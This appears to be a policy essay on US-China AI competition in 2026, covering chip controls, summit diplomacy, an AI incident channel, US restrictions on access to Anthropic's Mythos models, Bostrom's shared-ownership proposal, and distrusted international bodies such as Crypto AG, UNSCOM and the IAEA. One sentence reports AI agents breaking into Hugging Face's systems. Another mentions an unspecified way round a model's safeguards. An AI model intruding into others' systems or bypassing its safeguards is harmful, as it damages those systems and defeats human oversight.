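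China is short of computing power, so it gives up a lot by turning down the best chips on offer. That choice makes sense if Beijing expects the competition to last many years and wants to be free of American pressure by the end, but much less sense if it thinks that whoever is ahead in two years will win everything. A simpler explanation for some of the reluctance is that Washington has reportedly hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments.

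For now, China complies with some controls and evades others. Once it has good chips of its own, its behaviour will show whether it had accepted the American lead or only tolerated it.

### What Beijing says it fears

Chinese officials describe the danger of American policy mostly in economic terms. The Commerce Ministry speaks of protecting "sovereignty, security and development interests", and its complaints in November concerned trade, Chinese companies and supply chains. In Fearon's terms, China's public worry is that it will have to accept worse bargains, which is unlike the fear of trampling that Patell and Guest describe.

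Chinese leaders also talk about losing control of AI, a fear that does not depend on which country is ahead. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Beijing probably does not believe it is in a race to superintelligence, or at least not one that will end soon. Visitors from the Atlantic Council found it "doubling down on deployment", putting AI into factories and robotaxis, while American companies worried about who would reach AGI first. IAPS and Mazarr reached similar conclusions from Chinese experts' views. The small number of chip orders also fits this interpretation. But if Beijing did fear an American breakthrough, it would have good reason to hide that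 fear, and the Chinese military may think differently from the economic ministries.

The name of the new talks is not evidence of how either government views the other's AI progress. Washington calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump has ordered the government to use "super intelligence" for all artificial intelligence. The November chip rule, for example, uses "SI tool" for a program that recommends products to shoppers. ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Trump said Xi seemed to like the term, but official Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting kept to "artificial intelligence". According to the same report, both presidents had rebuffed calls from American technology companies to slow AI development. If Beijing expected the United States to reach a decisive advantage soon, it would have had good reason to welcome those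 calls.

### The summits of 2026 and the incident channel

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would start talks on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They also adopted a Chinese phrase, "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that the phrase covers politics and economics as well as the military balance. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that Xi, at the White House in September, described it as mostly cooperation, with "moderate competition" and manageable differences.

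The September summit produced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which both governments confirmed, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

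A channel needs rules about when to use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason. Such break-ins were already a concern, because agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Triolo thinks the channel could survive tension between the two countries if it protects sensitive information.

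The channel could keep an accident from looking like an attack, but it would not make either country trust the other's intentions. In the earlier formula, a call about a runaway agent would stop a rival from wrongly raising p, its distrust of the leader. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows.

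After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", a large difference because armies already use AI for many small tasks. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. When Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing. The agreement Bessent described is broader but much easier to deny, and it limits neither side's progress in AI.

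Trump also said at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He seems willing to warn China about accidents and discuss military uses, but not to accept limits on the American lead.

### Relations after Shenzhen

The economic conflict continued despite the friendly summit. On 25 November Washington announced plans for 20 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods. On 30 November it warned American companies that new Chinese decrees had made China riskier for business, and the same day Beijing announced plans to restrict exports of humanoid robots on national security grounds, according to Martin's *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*.

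Some of the decrees let China penalise foreign companies that it thinks threaten its supply chains or that obey "improper" foreign laws, according to The Standard's *US warns recent Beijing rules make China 'riskier' for firms* (2026). A company could therefore break Chinese law by complying with American export controls. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the rules target no particular country and that Washington has imposed export controls and sanctions for years, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Each government now describes the other's controls as aggression and its own as ordinary security policy. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

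### Reassurance that depends on two people

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge of things" they would "never have a problem", NDTV reports. He meant it warmly, but it is a poor guarantee for China because it doesn't cover their successors. This is the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. Trump has about two years left in office, and Xi, who is 73, has no fixed end to his rule. The promise may even have led Xi to expect trouble later.

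In the earlier example, the rival attacks once p reaches 0.33. Suppose it puts p at 0.1 while a friendly president is in office and at 0.5 under his successor. If the leader is equally likely to gain a decisive advantage before or after the change, the average is 0.3 and the rival does not attack. If the advantage is twice as likely to come after the change, the average is about 0.37 and the rival attacks, although its opinion of the president has not changed. An attack on the United States would harm China far more than the example assumes, but the same reasoning applies to responses that would hurt China less, such as withholding minerals.

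Personal trust was an unreliable guide even while both men were in charge. In late 2025, Chinese officials saw Trump and Bessent as the "good cops" of American policy and thought surprises came from other departments, usually Commerce. A year later, Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule that Beijing most objected to, and Commerce issued it three days before the summit. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's choice to compete.

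Trump's Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections, which showed how quickly the people around a president can change. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai took Trump's friendliness in Shenzhen as a sign that the result had not changed his basic approach to China. But William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls once the new Congress sits in January.

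Some Democrats also want to restrain American AI companies. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If Congress did this and also restricted chip exports to China, it would make it harder for China to catch up while slowing China's American rivals. Beijing would probably welcome that combination if its main fear were an American superintelligence. If it cares more about its own industry, as its public complaints suggest, it would mostly see the loss of chips.

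## When the leader is a company

The leading AI developers are companies, and a rival could treat them as separate from their governments. China's armed forces did not make that distinction with AlphaGo's developer. AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016 and, Lawfare reported, beat the world champion, Ke Jie, at an event in China the next year.

Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* uses more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to measure the military's reaction to AlphaGo. It applies synthetic control, which builds a comparison from other data that moved in step with the real series before an event and counts any later gap as the event's effect. The military published significantly more on AI after AlphaGo. Xiao calls this a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

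The increase alone shows only that the researchers were impressed. The evidence that they had American power in mind comes from Xiao's reading of the texts. DeepMind is based in London, so they were judging it by its owner's nationality, much as Washington's November chip rule treats foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. How they would have reacted to the same feat by a French-owned company is unknown. They also had a reason to stress a foreign threat, since doing so helps justify a research budget.

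### What the companies have done to invite this view

Patell and Guest think the difference between a company and a state matters less than it seems. Contractors already make many American weapons, and the government could buy strategic AI in the same way. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The government might also get more involved with these companies later, and adversaries might believe in close links that do not exist.

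Some companies have taken sides without being told to. The Next Web calls Anthropic the most hawkish American laboratory on China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants high-end chips kept out of China and has accused the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba of training on the outputs of Anthropic's models. People in China can generally reach ChatGPT with a VPN and a foreign phone number, but Anthropic closes accounts it suspects are controlled by people in China, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*.

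In the spring of 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic immediately refused. Although Anthropic is a private company, the request put the US National Security Council on high alert, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, which relied on the New York Times.

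Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at about the same time, so it was hardly doing whatever the government wanted. But the dispute might not reassure a rival much, because a company can disagree with its own military and still want its country to stay ahead.

Americans make the same judgment about Chinese companies. *Red Lines* (2026), an American think-tank report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and argues that the Communist Party erases the boundaries between the state, the military and private business.

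### Whom Europeans blamed when they lost access

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave a preview version to selected organisations, mostly American, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Schaefer's (2026) *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* presented the restricted access as the company's decision and warned that it could deepen Europe's dependence on American technology providers. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, a weaker source, claimed that the White House controlled foreign access and had told the European Commission to ask Washington for permission. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic or the White House was keeping them out.

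Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version without the strongest hacking abilities, and Mythos 5, a more powerful version for selected users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood the problem to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that Gartner, a technology research firm, said this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

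None of the politicians quoted in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) blamed Anthropic. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said others can unplug infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, accepted that the United States was right to take its security seriously, but objected to relying on access that "can be switched off overnight by a foreign government" (quoted by Techstrong.it). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) also attributed the restrictions to the American administration and warned that such cutoffs were becoming normal.

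Others were less specific about who was to blame. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, spoke of "overreliance on certain models" and said it was never good to have only one option. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, wanted to avoid depending on "one company or one third country". The remedy for a government that has lost access is the same whether it depended on a company or a country.

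These governments wanted to hedge. Politicians from parties that agree on little else, including France's Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella and the Netherlands' Geert Wilders, called for European control over AI, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Australian security agencies had received the Mythos preview only two weeks before the order, and the cutoff renewed calls there for home-grown AI, according to Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic’s most advanced AI*.

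This movement began before the cutoff. Nine days earlier, the European Union had published a plan to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, counts 46 countries that are putting public money into some 135 AI projects of their own. But hedging can provoke the restrictions it is meant to guard against. In another of the three papers, Xiao argues that governments often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to erode, so Europe might face more American restrictions for a while as it neared independence.

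Chinese models are one alternative. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so a user can keep a copy that no government can switch off. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, told Axios that such models would be an attractive backup for some purposes. *Red Lines* treats the fact that anyone can download them as part of the threat. The way a company distributes its models can therefore reassure one government and alarm another, whatever the company's nationality. Leicht also said that no country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make Washington hesitate.

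Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that more than 100 American companies and institutions could have access to Mythos 5 again (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and had given the authorities their details (LB.ua, 2026, *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5*, citing Reuters). In 2016, Chinese researchers who saw AlphaGo as a display of American power had no comparable example of the US government deciding who could use a company's AI.

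### What Beijing held against Anthropic

In August, before the summit that produced the Super Intelligence Dialogue, Chinese officials questioned why Anthropic had denied China access to Mythos for normal purposes, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, which relayed a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. They also thought models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons and were considering a list of countermeasures.

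The complaint about access treats Anthropic as a supplier that discriminates against Chinese customers, while the fear of a weapon is probably about the American government, which is the most likely to use one against China. Beijing can hold both views at once. A rival that thinks the company refuses it service and the state might attack it has little reason to distinguish between the company and the state, and an American company's lead will worry it about as much as an American government laboratory's would.

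A rival could still see some benefit in private ownership. A company's executives, staff and shareholders might refuse to help with an attack, and a government laboratory would be less likely to refuse. In the earlier example, the rival attacks if it sees more than about a one-in-three chance that the leader would use a decisive advantage against it. Suppose it trusts the company completely but sees an even chance that the American government would misuse such an advantage. It should then attack only if it thinks the government is more than about two-thirds likely to be directing the company by the time the company gains that advantage. The June order shows that Washington can stop a company from supplying a model, but not that it could make a company help attack another country. Still, a cautious rival would probably raise its estimate of the chance of government control.

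### Selling foreigners a share of the leader

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks outsiders could have a stake in a leading company instead of merely fearing it. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under their host government's rules, with shares on sale to people and governments around the world. He regards present arrangements as a rough version of this, since anyone can already buy shares in Google's parent company.

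In his fullest example, an American company sells several classes of share. Class A gives one vote per share, class B ten and class C 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy class A, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could invest up to perhaps 20 per cent per country.

Shares in the company would give outsiders part of the profits and some say in what it develops and sells. Politicians and business leaders in many countries would also have a personal reason to defend the company's property rights. A rival that owned part of the first AGI might feel less need to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom points out that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population, whereas share ownership would exclude mainly people without savings, and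 governments or charities could buy shares for them.

A rival could have very little say in the company. If 1 per cent of the shares were class C and the rest class A, and China stayed out of the framework but bought 20 per cent of the company, it would have less than 2 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the vote numbers are only illustrations and that control should ideally be widely spread. One reader of his paper wanted to dilute existing owners' stakes heavily to keep a few early investors from dominating. But a government that did this would weaken confidence in property rights, and the whole proposal depends on that confidence.

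Washington might not let China buy shares. A government committee can already block foreign investment in sensitive companies or restrict investors' votes and access to information. Bostrom concedes that rivals might need special waivers. In his basic model, the United States can still withhold chips, so China could own part of a company that American chip controls protect from Chinese competition.

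### Whether the home state would respect the shareholders

The obvious danger is that the US government seizes the company. Bostrom thinks an AGI company might be at greater risk of this than today's arms manufacturers, because it could make enormous profits while people blamed it for destroying jobs. But he argues that American property rights are more secure than American promises to other governments. Roosevelt promised Churchill atomic cooperation after the war, and Congress ended it in 1946. A later act of Congress can also override a treaty, but the Fifth Amendment requires due process and fair payment when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue under it.

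He would add other safeguards, some of them untried:

| Safeguard | How it would protect outsiders | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional property rights | Foreign shareholders could sue | Courts mostly award money, often years later |
| Treaties | Seizure would damage relations with other governments | Congress could pass a law that overrides them |
| Data centres and model weights abroad | Washington could not seize the whole company | It could still use whatever was at home |
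| Keys held by several countries | Enough of them acting together could shut down American data centres | Washington would have to allow this, and might copy the model to military computers first |
| Influential investors | They would lobby against confiscation | They might not mind restrictions that hurt only foreigners |

Compensation is a poor remedy for a government worried about its security. Bostrom himself gives the example of the Black Hills, which the United States took from the Sioux in 1876–77 in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. China would similarly care less about the price of its shares than about what the American government did with the AI. The American government can also freeze foreign assets in an emergency, as it and its allies did in 2022 with about $300 billion of Russia's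 central bank reserves.

The June order exposes a bigger gap, because Washington decided who could use Anthropic's models without taking any shares or profits. Under a similar order, foreign shareholders in Bostrom's company could keep all their shares and votes but still lose access along with everyone else. Bostrom expects the host government to restrict sales in this way. He thinks rivals may build their own AGI because they fear such restrictions, even if they trust Washington to respect their shares.

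A rival's shares in the company would be worth most if the American government left the company alone, and least in the situation the rival fears. They offer some protection against the slow economic losses that Chinese officials complain about, since China would profit from an American success, but little against trampling. The personal incentive is doubtful too, because a Chinese official with a fortune in an American AI company would probably look disloyal in Beijing.

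Bostrom claims only that shareholding might slightly reduce the urgency or scale of rivals' programmes, compared with a government project or a closely held company. He also accepts that China might be readier to close its own programmes in favour of a joint intergovernmental project than in favour of an American company, even one in which it could invest on equal terms. But some outsiders have distrusted international bodies too. A company's stated nationality can also be misleading. Governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, and eventually learned that American and West German intelligence had secretly owned it.

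## International bodies that rivals distrusted or refused to join

The prediction that rivals would tolerate a neutral body assumes that they can recognise one. But some governments have trusted an organisation that secretly served a great power, and others have refused to deal with bodies whose staff seem to have behaved honestly.

### Crypto AG and its Swiss address

Crypto AG made machines that encrypted diplomatic and military messages. Its customers were governments protecting their own secrets, so they had good reason to choose carefully. Part of the company's appeal was that it was Swiss, since Switzerland belonged to no alliance and had stayed out of both world wars.

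In February 2020 the Washington Post and two broadcasters, Germany's ZDF and Switzerland's SRF, reported on secret CIA and West German histories of the Swiss company Crypto AG. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had bought it together in 1970 and hidden their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. The company then sold many customers machines with deliberately weak encryption, which let American and German analysts read their messages. More than 120 countries bought from it over the decades. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its own until 2018.

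Some customers became suspicious long before anyone had proof. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the owners. Argentina, Saudi Arabia and several other customers then suspended or cancelled their contracts. According to the CIA history, Iran started buying again almost at once. It may have believed Bühler or had no better supplier. The Soviet Union and China, which had the most to fear from American spying, never bought the machines.

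A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about Crypto AG's foreign owners since 1993. Crypto AG was a business and never claimed to act for the world's governments, so it is an imperfect comparison for an international AI body. But such a body would also need a host country, and the host's agencies might know more than they tell the members.

### UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq

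After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying them. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane and analysts. UNSCOM had good reason to accept the help, because Iraq was hiding much of its work and did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. From 1996, inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi guards who were moving evidence to keep it from them.

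Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In the autumn of 1997 it expelled the Americans among them. In January 1998 it blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine, because it had too many American and British members. By the end of October it had stopped cooperating altogether. The inspectors left in mid-December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing to punish Iraq for its obstruction.

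American newspapers reported in January 1999 that Washington had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq. In March the Washington Post, citing American government employees and documents, described a separate three-year operation. American technicians working under UN cover had hidden listening equipment in the towers that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and used it to intercept Iraqi military messages without telling UNSCOM. American officials said publicly that they had only supported the inspectors' mission. Richard Butler, the Australian who ran UNSCOM, denied letting anyone use the commission for their own spying.

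UNSCOM inspectors trying to learn how Iraq hid its weapons had to study the security units that also protected Saddam Hussein. William Arkin, a military analyst, counted 100 targets in the December bombing, of which 13 were weapons or missile facilities and 49 belonged to the regime. He argued that UNSCOM's work had helped identify the targets.

Iraq never let UNSCOM back. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of on loan from governments. This removed one of Iraq's main complaints, but Iraq refused the new inspectors for almost three years and admitted them only in late 2002, under threat of invasion. They found no significant stocks of banned weapons, but the United States still invaded.

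Iraq was right that the United States had spied through UNSCOM. But Iraq had been obstructing inspectors since 1991, five years before the hidden spying equipment was installed, so the spying cannot have been its original reason. Iraq had both something to hide and a fair complaint, and either may lead a government to obstruct inspectors.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency and Iran

The IAEA's inspectors report to a Board of Governors of 35 countries. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iran said the agency had given Israel a pretext for the attack. Iranian officials also accused the agency of passing information about their scientists to Israel, but the documents that Iranian media offered as proof were not independently confirmed.

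The timing looked bad for the agency, but Israel had prepared its attack long before the vote. Days into the war, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. The agency has contradicted Washington too. In March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger were not authentic. But Iran could point to a leaked American cable from 2009, in which diplomats reported that his successor, Yukiya Amano, had assured them he was on their side over Iran. The agency had the same charter under both men, so a rival cannot judge such a body by its charter alone.

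In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency's inspectors left. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but later that month the UN's old sanctions on Iran came back into force at the request of Britain, France and Germany. Iran ended the Cairo agreement in November after the agency's Board voted to criticize it again.

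The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that the agency had not entered Iran's key nuclear sites since June 2025, and that the war that began in February 2026 had damaged nuclear facilities again. According to the Iranian news agency Mehr, Grossi told the Board in November that the agency had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium for about 18 months and could not rule out that some had gone to other uses. Mehr noted that Grossi was running for UN secretary-general. But every permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, so he had as much reason to please China and Russia as the United States.

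Iran's explanations come mostly through Iranian media, which are better evidence of its arguments than of what happened. In September Iran called the demand for normal inspections during continuing attacks "irrational", according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect. Iran's mission complained that the IAEA's Board "embraces the aggressor as a member", according to Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*.

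These statements make two objections, that the Board is biased and that inspections are dangerous while Iran is under threat. The danger would remain even if everyone at the agency were impartial. Before the 2025 strikes Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and outsiders do not know exactly where all of it is now. An attacker could use an honest report of its location to choose targets. In the earlier formula, suppose a state expects to lose 15 if it leaves Iran alone and has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the programme if it attacks. Attacking would save it 3, which is less than the assumed cost of 4. If inspections raised the chance to 40 per cent, attacking would save it 6 and become worthwhile. Soviet officials objected to the Baruch Plan's inspectors for the same reason.

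### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that will uphold the UN Charter and try to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". According to the Russian business site Klerk, it is meant to help members share technology and experience, coordinate national strategies and run joint research and training. Neither description includes a power to inspect anyone or to build advanced AI itself.

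The founders included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to the news site Arab48. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories. Iran joined in August, and its officials called for affordable access to AI models and computing power at the first summit in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

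By the end of November the organisation had a legal basis but little else. China ratified the agreement that month, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a personal page that relays a Foreign Ministry briefing and is a weak source. China was still promising to get the organisation physically running. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. Klerk gives that date for the agreement as a whole, but may be confusing it with Russia's acceptance.

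No member of the G7 group of rich democracies and no EU country was among Waico's original signatories, according to *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times. China has invited the European Commission to join, and the Commission told national experts about the offer in October, according to the Azerbaijani newspaper Zerkalo. In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also invited the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The EU has instead joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and other things AI needs.

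WAICO is formally as independent as any other intergovernmental body, but China proposed it, hosts it, holds the treaty documents and provides much of what members hope to gain. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi announced in 2023. He meant this as praise, but a government that suspects WAICO of serving China could cite it as evidence.

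### The United Nations panel and the American vote against it

In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to report on AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss them. The secretary-general picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN offices. According to AP (2026), two members are American and two are Chinese. All members serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The panel can advise governments but has no power over them.

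The United States still insisted on a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, called the panel a "significant overreach" by the UN. She said that Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it was unclear how the UN had chosen the members.

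Ukraine supported the UN's artificial intelligence panel but objected to one of its 40 members, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the man had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Britain voted in favour but asked the panel to publish its rules for weighing evidence and handling disagreements, because the panel's reports would be useful only if people trusted its independence.

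The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July. It gives every government an equal seat, according to a UN press release, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026). The release also says that in more than 1,500 written submissions, governments put help with building AI skills and capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At the Security Council in September, the American delegate rejected global governance of AI, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly, according to the Russian technology site CNews.

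Some criticism of these institutions is unrelated to great-power rivalry. In July a UN agency launched a separate commission whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Academics and campaigners complained in an open letter that it had no places for them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

### Sponsor, rules or interests

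In November, governments voted on the UN panel again, this time on a draft that Russia introduced with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The draft supported the panel and the dialogue. A General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions. The whole Assembly is due to vote in December.

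| | Appointing the UN panel, February | Russia's draft backing the panel, November | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Outside, invited | Leader |
| EU countries | For | Against | Outside, Commission invited | Member |
| China | For | For | Founder and host | Outside |
| Russia | For | For | Founding member | Outside |

The Europeans had welcomed the panel nine months earlier, so Russia's sponsorship might explain why they changed sides. But the draft also went further than the February decision, calling for technology to be shared with developing countries and warning against a few companies and states monopolising AI. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. Mexico had similar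 worries about procedure but voted in favour.

An earlier resolution suggests that a rival's sponsorship is not always a problem. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. That resolution made few demands, and the United States had a different president at the time. The Europeans' vote in November probably reflected both the sponsor and the text, and there is no way to tell how much each mattered.

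Practical interests explain much of WAICO's membership. Its members want training, computing power and models, and China is offering help. American companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to two of the founders, Indonesia and Brazil. Both countries signed before that rule appeared, but their access to American chips was already uncertain. Most of the Western countries that stayed out would gain little technology they lack by joining, and might annoy Washington.

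Iran is the clearest sign that a body's dominant member affects whether other states accept it. Iran refuses IAEA inspectors partly because the United States sits on the agency's Board, but it joined WAICO, which China plainly leads. However, WAICO does not require inspections of its members' uranium or data centres, and Iran might view it differently if it did.

### Why the leading state may refuse a neutral body

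The usual claim is about how rivals would respond to a neutral body that led in AI. For such a body to take the lead, the United States, which leads today, would have to join it, hand over its lead or be overtaken. In the last two cases the United States would itself become a rival, and it already objects to an advisory panel that has no power over it.

Lovelace's explanation was that authoritarian governments might influence UN bodies. But in September the Trump administration agreed to hold its own AI talks with China, the most powerful of those governments. Nobody can outvote the United States in bilateral talks, whereas at the UN, where each country has one vote, it lost by 117 to two. Many smaller countries like the UN because no single state controls it, and Washington dislikes it for the same reason. In 1946, when the United States could count on a majority at the UN, the Soviet Union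 objected to losing its veto.

The earlier example shows why the leader and its rival would value the same neutral joint body differently. The rival expects to lose 15 if a hostile state leads in AI and 3 if a joint body does, so the joint body saves it 12. The leader expects to lose nothing if its own government stays ahead, so a joint body would raise its expected loss from zero to 3. The leader would benefit only if it thought a hostile state was otherwise fairly likely to overtake it. If it put that chance at one in five, keeping its lead would also have an expected loss of 3 (a fifth of 15). This leaves out the profits and influence that come with being ahead, so in practice the leader would have to think the risk was higher than that.

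President Trump told the UN in September that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there, CNews reported. A government that believes this sees little danger of being overtaken, and so has little reason to want a joint body. It would have more reason if it also feared losing control of its own AI, or if China drew level. A different president might also take a different view. Two years earlier, the Biden administration had sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, although that was an American text and did not bind anyone.

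China's support for international governance may also depend on its position in AI. It is behind, so it gains from rules that spread technology and limit monopolies. If it took the lead, it might value those rules less, and nothing it has done at the UN shows whether it would.

### What made governments distrust these bodies

The same five features of international bodies led to distrust again and again.

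| Feature | Where it caused distrust | What the problem was |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | UNSCOM, the UN panel | Governments paid most of UNSCOM's inspectors, and Ukraine doubted the independence of a panel member nominated by Russia |
| Funding | Crypto AG, the Global Dialogue | The CIA and the BND secretly owned the company, and Zambia abstained in November because poor countries had no secure funding to take part |
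| Location | Crypto AG, WAICO | Swiss intelligence kept the secret, and China hosts the organisation it founded |
| Access to secrets | UNSCOM, the IAEA | Information that inspectors need can also help an attacker choose targets |
| Voting majorities | The IAEA's Board, the UN General Assembly | Iran and the United States each expect to lose votes |

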